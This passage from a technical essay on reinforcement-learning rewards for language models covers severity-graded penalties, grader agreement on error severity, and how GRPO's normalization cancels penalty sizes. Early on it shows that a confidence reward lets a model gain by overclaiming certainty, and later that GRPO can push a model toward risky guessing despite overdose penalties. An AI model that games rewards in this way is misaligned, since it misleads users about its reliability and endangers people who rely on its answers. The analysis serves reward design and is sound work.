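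When L is 0, the average reward is 0.05, and only the correct dose becomes more likely. This is a reason to start with a small penalty and raise it later, as Knox and colleagues suggest for collisions.

The same formula exposes a flaw in SEVA's reward for confidence. The model states a confidence γ between 0 and 1, and the reward adds 0.15γ if the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10γ if it is wrong. Yuan and colleagues call this a calibration term, meaning that it should make the stated confidence match how often the model is right. But if the verdict has probability c of being right, the term averages γ(0.25c − 0.10), so whenever c is above 0.4, the model gets the most reward by claiming complete confidence. Since the verdict is yes or no, even a coin toss is right half the time, so claiming certainty is almost always the best choice. A penalty equal to the squared difference between the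 stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) would make c the best confidence to state.

A fixed penalty also trains the model to use a single level of caution. Developers can avoid this by stating the required confidence in the prompt and setting the penalty L to match. A wrong answer would lose 3 points if the required confidence is 75 percent, and 9 points if it is 90 percent. In principle, the same model could then learn to guess freely in a quiz and be careful on a hospital ward, but only if it can tell how likely it is to be right.

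### When the penalty depends on the likely error

A single L treats all wrong answers alike, so a model that is 95 percent sure of a dose gets the same advice whether it would be wrong by 5 mg or by a factor of ten. To take account of severity, write L_k for the penalty of an error of grade k, and s_k for the probability that the error has that grade if the answer is wrong. The threshold keeps its form, with the average penalty in place of L:

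$$c > \frac{\bar L}{1+\bar L}, \qquad \bar L = \sum_k s_k L_k$$

Suppose a near miss has a penalty of 0.1 and a tenfold overdose a penalty of 99.

| If the answer is wrong, it is | Average penalty | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always a near miss | 0.1 | 9% |
| A near miss 9 times in 10, otherwise an overdose | 9.99 | 91% |
| Always an overdose | 99 | 99% |

In the second row, 90 percent of the errors are harmless, but the overdoses account for 99 percent of the average penalty. A model that is 95 percent confident should answer in the first two cases and decline in the third.

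If a near miss is more useful to the nurse than "I don't know", its penalty is negative, as in the graded rewards used earlier for the dose question, where "495 mg" earned 0.8 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. In that case, if the worst possible outcome is a near miss, the model should answer no matter how unsure it is of the exact figure.

A model trained this way has to learn how it is likely to be wrong as well as how often. It can learn this only if the reward distinguishes near misses from overdoses. A program that checks whether the answer equals 500 mg doesn't make that distinction, so someone still has to grade the wrong answers.

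## Do people and automated judges agree on severity?

Rewards based on the severity of errors require graders who agree on severity. If one pharmacist calls an error major and another calls it critical, the model's reward depends partly on who graded it.

Researchers measure agreement mainly with two statistics. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two graders agree than they would by chance:

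$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the graders agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation measures agreement as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the graders.

The correction for chance matters most when severe errors are rare. If two pharmacists each label a random 5 percent of answers critical, they will agree on 90.5 percent of all answers, but their kappa will be 0.

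### Translators

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, calculated kappa for two sets of English–German translations that experts had annotated with MQM. The sets came from WMT, an annual translation competition. Kappa was 0.208 for the 2020 set and 0.230 for the 2021 set. In the researchers' own eight tasks, kappa ranged from 0.234 to 0.544 and averaged 0.35, even though the annotators had two rounds of training and a second pair of experts corrected the annotations.

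These figures mix disagreement about whether a sentence contains an error with disagreement about how bad the error is. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to separate the two. MQM annotators in that study repeated their work after two months. They marked an overlapping error 29.3 percent of the time, and an overlapping error with the same severity 16.9 percent of the time. So when they found the same error again, they gave it the same severity in about 58 percent of cases. About two-thirds of all marked errors were minor, so chance alone would give roughly 56 percent. The errors that people find twice may not be typical, but this is still a very poor result for experienced professionals choosing mostly between "minor" and "major".

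Kocmi and colleagues propose a simpler protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark each error as minor or major without naming its type, then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100.

| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between different annotators | 0.281 | 0.482 |
| Correlation with own scores two months earlier | 0.189 | 0.403 |
| Median time per segment | 49 s | 34 s |

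The comparison between annotators is somewhat biased towards ESA, because the two MQM campaigns used different software and one marked over six times as many errors as the other. MQM did better on another measure of self-agreement, based on ranks. The study also covers only one language pair.

The improvement seems to come largely from the overall score. When the researchers ignored that score and added up the marked errors with the usual MQM weights, the results matched an independent set of expert annotations less closely. An overall score may therefore be the more reliable reward, but it gives the training algorithm no information about which words were wrong.

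Showing annotators a machine's suggestions raises agreement further. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark likely errors in advance, and the correlation between annotators' overall scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533. Some of that rise must come from annotators starting with the same suggestions, which would raise agreement even if the suggestions were wrong. But the annotators did more than accept the suggestions, since they caught 71 percent of the errors that the researchers had planted and the machine had left unmarked, compared with 56 percent for annotators working without help.

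### Which errors people mind

For *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote Chinese descriptions of photographs and changed one detail in each: the person's age or gender, or the colour or type of their clothing. Twenty-five university students rated 64 items from 0 to 100, half alongside the photograph and half alongside a correct description. Several language models rated the same items.

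The table gives the average ratings for items with a photograph, calculated from the study's statistical model. A lower rating means a worse error.

| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25.2 | 36.7 | 25.4 |
| Colour | 32.7 | 47.9 | 28.8 |
| Age | 52.8 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| Type of clothing | 53.4 | 58.8 | 34.6 |

People penalized gender errors most and colour errors next. GPT-4o penalized colour errors much less than people did, and rated them slightly less serious than age errors. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, came closest to the human order, but its ratings span 14 points, compared with 28 for people. A reward based on Doubao's ratings would rank these errors almost correctly but halve the differences between them.

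Ratings from DeepSeek-V3, which saw only the text, had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of the text-only items, the highest of any model. But it rated colour and age errors about the same, while people rated colour errors 12 points lower than age errors. A model's ratings can therefore correlate well with people's overall even if it consistently misjudges one kind of error.

People's ranking of errors also varies between studies. In an earlier study, from 2020, participants recruited online saw a correct description beside the photograph and rated colour errors as the most severe and age errors as the least. Getting the colour of a stranger's shirt wrong is unlikely to cause harm, so these ratings reflect how wrong a description feels more than how much harm it could do.

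### Newer judges and medical harm

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges do better in some settings. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of the harm done when models leave out medical information, reports that Gemini 3 Flash and a physician gave the same grade 69 percent of the time on 100 answers, as often as two physicians did. However, the physicians' average grades were only about half a point above zero, so most of the answers contained little harm and left little room for disagreement.

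Agreement is harder to reach on the top grade. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician graded 20 medical facts as critical, supporting or peripheral without seeing the grades that two models had agreed on. The clinician's grades matched the models' for 14 facts and were never more than one step apart, but the clinician agreed with only three of the models' seven critical grades. Twenty facts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result casts doubt on the critical grade, which would carry the largest penalty.

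*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, counts a recommendation as severe only if every rater calls it severe. Otherwise, the grade drops by one step. This prevents false alarms, but it makes the number of errors counted as severe depend on the size of the panel. If each rater independently recognizes a severe error 80 percent of the time, a panel of three will unanimously recognize about 51 percent of severe errors, and a panel of five about 33 percent.

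Some validation studies don't test the severity grades. The judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health chatbots, grades harm from 1 to 5, but the experts who checked it said only whether each conversation was harmful. They agreed with the judge 78 to 87 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.33 to 0.39. This yes-or-no check can't show whether a conversation graded 4 is more harmful than one graded 3, although the paper concludes that the severity scale captures clinically meaningful distinctions.

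### ERRORQUAKE

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), the largest study of graded factual errors, put 10,000 questions to 21 models. It grades each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A trivial imprecision scores 0.5, a wrong country of origin scores 2, and an answer built around a wrong central claim scores 3. A largely invented answer, such as one citing a law that doesn't exist, scores 4. The scale measures how badly an answer misleads rather than how much harm it does, so an answer giving a drug dose ten times too high would probably score 2.5 or 3, lower than an answer that invents a book.

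Three experts scored 519 answers. The intraclass correlation was 0.66 for a single expert and 0.85 for the average of all three. It was 0.374 for a single automated judge and 0.545 for the average of two. The gap between experts and automated judges is probably smaller than it looks, because Wang chose the answers the experts scored to cover the whole range of severity, and more variation between items raises the correlation even if the graders are no more careful.

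The judges also gave high severity scores to harmless answers. An expert checked 340 answers that judges had scored at 2 and found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. These were typically correct answers that the model had rounded differently or added caveats to. A reward based on these scores would penalize a correct answer such as "about 500 mg" as a real error and discourage a model from expressing doubt.

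In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges flagged every answer that a human rater scored at 2.5 or higher. Wang reports this as 100 percent sensitivity, but the published rates imply that only two answers were that severe, and that the judges also flagged nine that the rater scored lower.

Wang's main claim is that models with equal error rates can differ in severity. To compare them, Wang borrows a formula for earthquakes:

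$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - b\,m$$

N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a reflects the total number of errors, and b describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A low b should therefore mean that a large share of a model's errors are severe.

Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b. Wang gives a higher figure, 85, based on human scores. But the three experts scored only about 35 answers for each of 15 models, too few to estimate 21 slopes, so 31 is the safer figure.

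The example Wang highlights does not support the claim. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on about 59 percent of questions, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. The lower b implies that DeepSeek should have the more severe errors. An appendix gives the actual counts per million answers, as scored by the judges.

| Severity of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
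| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek has fewer errors in four rows and almost the same number in the other. The slopes are misleading because Wang fits each one over a different range. In the full results, the range starts at 0.5 for DeepSeek and at 2.5 for Ministral.

Simple counts still support the claim that models with similar error rates can make different numbers of severe errors. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 61 percent of questions and Qwen3-Next-80B on 59 percent, but the judges gave a score of 3 or more to 9,750 of Llama's answers per million and 3,252 of Qwen's. A test that compares such counts found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates and significantly different numbers of severe errors. The largest ratio between two models with similar error rates is about 3.5, which is less than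 the "order of magnitude" Wang describes. Some of the difference may come from the judges, whose rate of exaggeration varied from 15 to 55 percent depending on the model.

Wang set pass marks for several checks in advance and reports the failures. One check merged the scale's nine levels into fewer and compared the new ranking of models by b with the original. The correlation needed to exceed 0.85, but it was only 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. Another check corrected for exaggerated scores and narrowly failed, at 0.847. Wang concludes that users must keep all nine levels. But the human rater in the pilot could reliably tell only about six apart, so the ranking depends on distinctions that people have trouble making.

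The study covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and excludes models trained to reason at length. Its results may not apply to the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Serious or not

If people can't use nine severity levels, two may be more realistic. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) asked whether automated judges can grade translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. They called an error major if it would materially mislead a reader who relied on the translation, for example by reversing who captures whom. An error was minor if a careful translator would correct it but the main meaning survived.

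In the first audit, one author labelled 300 translations, and a panel of three models graded the same ones by majority vote. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) repeated the audit with 500 translations and a stronger panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the kappa between author and panel. The last two figures for the second audit are calculated from its published counts.

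| Question | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, minor error or major error? | 0.422 | 0.559 |
| Any error at all? | 0.496 | 0.59 |
| Major error or not? | 0.649 | 0.77 |

Agreement was best on whether an error was major. It was much worse on whether there was any error at all, which is also a yes-or-no question, so having only two possible answers doesn't fully explain the better result. The difficulty is in separating minor errors from acceptable variation. The first panel missed about half of the errors that the author had marked. The second found 97 percent of them but also objected to 102 translations that the author considered valid.

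The kappa of 0.649 is uncertain because it depends on few major errors. The author and the panel each found 15 and agreed on ten, and agreement on just one more would have raised kappa to 0.72. The second audit has more major errors, 91 by the author's count, but Metzger deliberately included many difficult or high-risk translations, so its kappa may not apply to ordinary ones. In both audits, a single author with formal training in Pali supplied the human labels. The audits therefore don't measure how often two experts would agree, and the judges may have matched one person's idea of "major" rather than a shared one.

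Other studies found similar results. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), both people and models agreed less about minor errors than about major ones. The physicians in *First, do NOHARM* agreed more often on whether an action was appropriate than on its exact rating. Freitag and colleagues' decision to drop the "critical" grade is also consistent with these findings.

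A single distinction between serious errors and the rest is therefore the easiest to defend. Adding a critical grade would set the worst errors apart, but random misgrading would narrow the gap between the grades, even if the penalties were well chosen. The size of this effect depends on the penalties. If major and critical errors carry penalties of 5 and 25, and a judge confuses the two grades 20 percent of the time in each direction, the average penalty is 9 for a major error and 21 for a critical one. A critical error then counts 2.3 times as much as a major one, instead of 5 times.

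### Noise and differences in values

Graders can disagree because one of them slipped, or because they care about different things. Averaging helps with slips. If graders' slips are independent, the reliability of the average of k graders is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where r is the reliability of one grader. This is how three experts with an intraclass correlation of 0.66 reach 0.85 in ERRORQUAKE. By the same formula, about ten automated judges would be needed to match them.

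Ten judges may not be enough in practice, because their mistakes are not independent. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, automated judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four of its judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether a model had handled uncertainty properly. Averaging the four judges' scores would give a more stable result, but it would still be too lenient by that clinician's standard. Using a single judge is also risky. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scored answers to one set of diagnostic cases at 74 percent on average. Gemini gave the same average score, but GPT-5 gave 59 percent with the same rubric.

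Adding more people to a panel doesn't resolve differences in values. Suppose half of a panel thinks a rude but accurate answer to a frightened patient deserves a penalty of 1, and the other half thinks it deserves 25. The average is 13, which nobody on the panel supports, and recruiting a thousand more people like them would only make that average more precise. Willingness to pay has the same problem, because an average price doesn't show whose priorities it reflects. Someone has to either decide whose view counts or train different models for different users.

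Asking people to grade the same items twice helps to distinguish noise from differences in values, since a person's values rarely change in a few weeks. The ESA annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with their own earlier scores and 0.48 with other people's. If they had held firm but different views, they should have agreed with themselves more than with others. So most of the disagreement about translation looks like noise, and averaging the scores should help. That may not be true of medical advice, or of gender errors in captions, which Sun and colleagues think people judge harshly because of social norms.

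### How many grades a reward can carry

None of these studies varies the number of grades while keeping the answers and the graders the same. ERRORQUAKE and the Pali audits merge grades after people have assigned them, which isn't the same as giving people fewer grades to choose from.

To settle the question, researchers would start with several hundred wrong answers from one field, such as drug dosing, including enough dangerous ones to measure agreement about them. They would randomly assign pharmacists, nurses and patients to scales with two, three, five or nine grades, and have everyone grade some of the answers again a month later. Automated judges would grade the same answers. The repeated grades would measure noise, and any differences between the three groups beyond that noise would suggest differences in values.

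The researchers could then split each group into two panels and check whether the panels' average grades separate neighbouring levels in the same way. If two panels of a size that a developer can afford don't agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4, the reward should treat those grades the same. Finally, the researchers could train the same model separately on each scale and have experts who supplied none of the training grades compare the remaining errors. The five-grade scale would be worth its extra cost only if the model trained on it made fewer dangerous errors than the model trained on two grades.

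## Does the size of a penalty survive training?

Even if graders agree completely on severity, the training algorithm can remove most of the difference between the penalties for minor and critical errors. Suppose a developer sets the reward at 1 for a correct dose, −1 for a minor error and −25 for a critical one. Compared with a correct dose, a minor error loses 2 points and a critical one loses 26, which is 13 times as much. But GRPO converts these rewards into advantages before it updates the model, and the conversion can shrink that ratio to little more than 1.

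DeepMind's first Atari-playing agents, in 2013, learned from clipped rewards, in which every gain in score counted as 1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size. Clipping let the researchers use the same settings for games with very different scoring. But in Ms. Pac-Man, it would make a 10-point pellet worth as much as a 200-point ghost.

### Different penalties, identical advantages

The table shows what happens to three groups of four answers when GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

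| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of the minor error | Advantage of the critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.577 | −1.732 | – |
| 1, 1, 1, −25 | −5.5 | 11.26 | 0.577 | – | −1.732 |
| 1, 1, −1, −25 | −6 | 11 | 0.636 | 0.455 | −1.727 |

The critical error in the second row has the same advantage as the minor error in the first. Its penalty is 13 times as large, but so is the standard deviation. The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. If k of the G answers are errors of one grade and the rest are correct, the advantage of each error is

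$$\hat{A}_{\text{error}} = -\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

The penalty doesn't appear in this formula, so the advantage depends only on how rare the error is within the group. In a group of 64, a single minor error has an advantage of −7.9. If half the group are critical errors, each has an advantage of −1.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes the same loss of information when developers add two yes-or-no rewards together. If one of two answers earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both.

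The exchange rate stays the same in a group that contains both kinds of error. In the third row, the critical error is 13 times as far below the correct answers as the minor error is. But such groups can be uncommon. If a model makes minor errors in 10 percent of its answers and critical ones in 1 percent, only 4 percent of groups of eight answers contain both. Averaged over all possible groups, the advantage is 0.25 for a correct answer, −1.93 for a minor error and −2.58 for a critical one. The effective exchange rate is therefore about 1.3, and it would stay there even if the penalty for critical errors were unlimited.

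GRPO can completely erase differences in penalty size between prompts. If the only likely error on one prompt is an overdose and the only likely error on another is a clumsy sentence, GRPO corrects both equally strongly when the errors are equally common. This removes the trade-off between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum wanted prices to capture. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan routes for self-driving cars, warns that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can distort training when the scale of a reward expresses priorities. In a recommendation system described in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a suggestion that matches the choice of one person in 40 can get the same advantage as one that matches everybody's. One model's training diverged under this scheme, though another trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its lists.

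The division can even reverse the effect of a penalty. With rewards of 1 for the correct dose, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −599 for an overdose, guessing is worthwhile only if the risk of an overdose is below one in a thousand. Suppose the model guesses half the time and 1 percent of its guesses are overdoses. A guess then earns about −5 on average, so the model should stop guessing. But 96 percent of groups of eight contain no overdose, and in those groups correct guesses score above "I don't know". In the other groups, a lone overdose has an advantage of about −2.6, however large its penalty. Averaged over all groups, the advantage is about 0.88 for guessing and −0.88 for "I don't know", so GRPO trains the model to guess more.

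### When a minor error looks good

In the group with rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −25, the minor error has a positive advantage, so the update reinforces it. Subtracting the mean causes this, not the division. The next table shows the effects of the two steps separately. Its last row uses a remedy from *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which stops the baseline from falling below a fixed floor, here 0.

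| Method | Minor error among three correct answers | Critical error among three correct answers | Minor error in a group with a critical one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean and divide (GRPO) | −1.73 | −1.73 | 0.45 |
| Subtract the mean only | −1.5 | −19.5 | 5 |
| Subtract the mean or 0, whichever is higher | −1.5 | −25 | −1 |

Dropping the division restores the exchange rate of 13 between the first two columns, but the minor error in the last column still has a positive advantage. Garg and colleagues found that 18 percent of the outputs in one early batch of GRPO training were failures with positive advantages.

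The minor error gains probability only while frequent critical errors keep the policy's average reward below the reward for that error. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so adding the same constant to every advantage does not change the policy update on average. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that subtracting only the mean gives updates that are, on average, proportional to the correct ones. The remaining danger, which Shang and colleagues identified, is that a common near miss can delay learning of a rare correct answer.

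By the same reasoning, a floor changes individual updates much more than their average direction. Garg and colleagues' floor prevents wrong answers from getting a positive advantage, but it had only modest effects on the accuracy of a model that judged which of two solutions was correct. After training on coding problems, the model's accuracy was 1.6 points lower on coding than with GRPO but 1.5 points higher on mathematics. After training on mathematics, it was 1.5 points lower on mathematics and 0.2 points higher on coding.

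### Evidence against the division

Bereket and Leskovec provide the closest test of whether a large, occasional penalty survives training. They trained models to predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome, so a confident mistake received a much larger penalty than a hesitant one.

Suppose an event happens 80 percent of the time, and half the predictions in each group are 80 percent while the other half are 99 percent. When the event happens, the 99 percent prediction scores 0.21 higher. When it doesn't, that prediction scores 3.00 lower. The accurate prediction scores 0.43 higher on average. Dividing the scores by each group's standard deviation turns both gaps into 2. The overconfident prediction is then ahead by 2 in 80 percent of the groups and behind by 2 in the other 20 percent, so it scores 1.2 higher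 on average.

The experiments support this arithmetic. When a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the results of gene experiments, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67 and 68 percent, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

PPO, which doesn't divide rewards within a group, also reached 0.04, and its limit on the size of updates did not bias the predictions. Ramos and colleagues used PPO to compare their five severity maps for translation, so GRPO's division can't explain why the MQM map did so poorly in that comparison.

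The division also magnifies noise. If several answers are about equally good, the small differences between their scores come mostly from the reward model's mistakes, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes them as large as the differences between good and bad answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the division while training an 8-billion-parameter model on a reward model's scores. This raised the model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on creative-writing prompts. For mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, the change made little difference. Severity scores from an automated judge are more like the reward model's scores than right-or-wrong rewards, because they take many values and contain many mistakes.

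A reward meant to be negligible can become dominant in the same way. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Finishing the task earned 10 points, and a small extra reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, encouraged the model to predict what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the extra reward could supply most of the variation in reward, and the division scaled it up to full strength. Lowering the coefficient to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help, because the division cancelled the reduction. All three runs ended with success rates of 1 percent or less, and the models became very good at predicting uneventful surroundings. Removing only the division restored performance to the level reached without the extra reward.

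A severity map with a small bonus for politeness could have the same problem. If every answer in a group recommends the same overdose, the politest one gets a large positive advantage.

### Evidence for the division

Liu and colleagues found a serious drawback to dropping it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for the required format. The table gives averages over five runs. GDPO, their own method, normalizes each reward separately.

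| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable training. Another possible explanation is that the correctness reward outweighed the format reward because it had a wider range. The division strengthens the format reward in groups where the answers are equally correct. If this explanation is right, using a steep severity map without the division could leave minor errors uncorrected, because critical errors would account for most of each update.

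Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a related risk in *RAGEN-2*. When the rewards within a group barely differ, they have little effect on training, but the terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied stay at full strength. Those terms then dominate, and the model's reasoning can drift towards templates that hardly depend on the question. The researchers counter this by training only on the prompts whose rewards vary most. With a steep severity map, that would select mainly prompts whose answers include critical errors.

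In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the most developed defence of dividing by the standard deviation. They interpret the division as an adaptive step size. An update can overshoot if the expected reward curves sharply as the model's parameters change. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that this curvature is at most proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves the prompt. Because p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward, the division gives longer steps on prompts where they are safer.

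After 300 updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the division scored about 3 points higher on easier school mathematics problems, and 7 points higher on harder ones, than without it. The difference disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems.

This is a good argument about how fast a model learns, but not about which errors matter most. A larger penalty also increases the curvature of the expected reward, so a step size that adapts to the curvature will cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number avoids this, since it leaves the ratios between prompts unchanged. In one of Ge and colleagues' experiments with the larger model, this compromise did better than no division but worse than GRPO.

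Ge and colleagues also propose a method, IS-GRPO, that might keep training fast while preserving the effect of severity. It still divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, but it chooses prompts in proportion to that standard deviation. The two effects cancel on average, so the overall update points in the same direction as it would without the division. With graded rewards, prompts that lead to critical errors would come up more often, which would make up for the penalty size lost in the division. They tested the method only with right-or-wrong rewards.

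### Normalizing each grade separately

Liu and colleagues' GDPO computes an advantage for each reward before combining them. A developer could apply it to severity by using one check for minor errors and another for critical ones:

$$\hat{A} = w_{\text{minor}}\,\hat{A}_{\text{minor}} + w_{\text{critical}}\,\hat{A}_{\text{critical}}$$

The weights w are now applied after the division, so the division can't cancel them. A final step rescales the whole batch by a common factor. Before this step, with weights of 1 and 13, a minor error among three correct answers has an advantage of −1.73 and a critical one has −22.5. For the model that makes minor errors 10 percent of the time and critical ones 1 percent, the average exchange rate in groups of eight would be about 15, slightly above 13 because the division still penalises rarer errors more heavily.

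Limits on failures need the same precaution. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine GRPO with Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable prices on violations that *Safe RLHF* uses. If the algorithm adds up the reward and the priced violations before dividing, the price λₖ of violation k effectively becomes

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

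Here σₖ is the standard deviation of that violation within the group and σ_total is that of the combined score. Raising one penalty changes σ_total and therefore every other effective penalty. In the group with rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −25, lowering the last reward to −599 leaves the critical error's advantage at about −1.73 but shrinks the gap between a correct answer's advantage and the minor error's from 0.18 to 0.008. Girgis and colleagues report that normalizing the parts separately before combining them enforced limits more reliably in a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. *MO-GRPO* (2025) recommends the same step so that GRPO doesn't neglect rewards that vary little.

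Normalizing each reward separately does not guarantee that changing the weights will change a model's behavior. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, it first learned to keep its answers short because that was easier. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often it exceeded the limit. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

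Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried four versions of separate normalization on a search agent, and none beat a single gated reward. Verma's explanation is that accuracy, sourcing and cost tended to be correlated, so the separate training signals contradicted and partly cancelled one another. One version ran out of memory and others changed more than the normalization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. But minor and critical errors might also be correlated, for example if both come from the same gap in the model's knowledge.

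### Errors that never appear

None of these methods can use a penalty for an error that the model doesn't make during training. If each output has probability q of recommending an overdose, a batch of n outputs contains at least one such recommendation with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n.

Liu and colleagues used a batch size of 512, with 4 outputs per prompt for tool calling and 16 for mathematics. If that means 512 prompts, each batch has 2,048 or 8,192 outputs. Suppose a model recommends an overdose once in every 10,000 answers. The chance that a batch includes at least one overdose is then about 19 percent for the smaller batch and 56 percent for the larger one. Over 100 updates with the smaller batch, the model would recommend about 20 overdoses in 204,800 outputs. Once deployed, the same model would recommend 100 overdoses for every million questions about doses.

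Dropping the division gives each of those 20 examples more weight, but it also makes training less stable. In a group with three correct answers, an overdose with a reward of −599 has an advantage of −450. One such group might appear every five batches and outweigh everything else in its batch. Developers usually cap the overall size of an update to prevent this, but the cap again removes much of the effect of the penalty's size.

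Looking for dangerous prompts, as Dai and colleagues did, is more promising. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average, and real errors probably cluster on certain prompts. Suppose all the overdoses come from one prompt in a thousand, and the model gets the dose dangerously wrong in a tenth of its answers to such prompts. A group of 16 answers to one of them has an 81 percent chance of containing an overdose. A developer who finds these prompts can train on them more often. This also changes the exchange rate, because errors on a prompt that appears 100 times as often have 100 times the influence on training. With GRPO, this may emphasize severe errors more dependably than raising the penalty, since the division doesn't cancel the effect of repetition.

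Developers can also write dangerous answers themselves and use each one as the worse output in a comparison. With methods such as DPO, a model can learn from these pairs even if it would almost never produce the dangerous answer itself, but it learns only about dangers that somebody thought to write down.

### A direct test

Researchers could test how much this matters in practice by training the same model on the same severity map with GRPO and four alternatives: subtracting only the mean, dividing by a batch-wide number, normalizing each grade separately, and choosing prompts as IS-GRPO does. Dropping the division changes the size of every update, so they would have to tune the learning rate for each method. They would also repeat each run several times, with critical penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 125 and the minor-error penalty fixed at 1.

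Graders who didn't know which method produced each answer would then count minor and critical errors separately. With 10,000 answers per model, they could distinguish a critical error rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent. If the arithmetic carries over to real training, raising the critical penalty from 5 to 125 should hardly change the number of critical errors under GRPO but should reduce it when the algorithm subtracts only the mean. If the count falls equally under both, developers can focus more on setting the right penalties than on GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

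## Do graded rewards make errors less serious?

Even when the penalties survive training, a model's errors can become milder on average while the number of dangerous ones doesn't fall. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about doses, and the developer sets a penalty of 1 for a minor error and 25 for a severe one. The table compares the model's errors before and after training.

| | Before | After |
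|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 10 | 40 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 10 |
| Average penalty per error | 13 | 5.8 |
| Average penalty per answer | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Average penalty of the ten worst answers | 25 | 25 |

The average penalty per error has more than halved, but the model recommends a dangerous dose as often as before and makes 30 more minor errors. The extra errors lower the average because they are milder than the errors the model already made. Anyone comparing the two models by this average alone would choose the worse one.

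### Milder mistakes about photographs

Researchers in image classification have run into this problem too. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) wanted classifiers to avoid the worst confusions, such as a self-driving car mistaking a person for a tree. They measured severity with a class hierarchy, which groups specific classes into broader ones, such as spaniels into dogs and dogs into animals. The severity of a mistake is the height in the hierarchy of the smallest group that contains both the right class and the predicted one, so mistaking a spaniel for a poodle is much less severe than mistaking it for a teapot.

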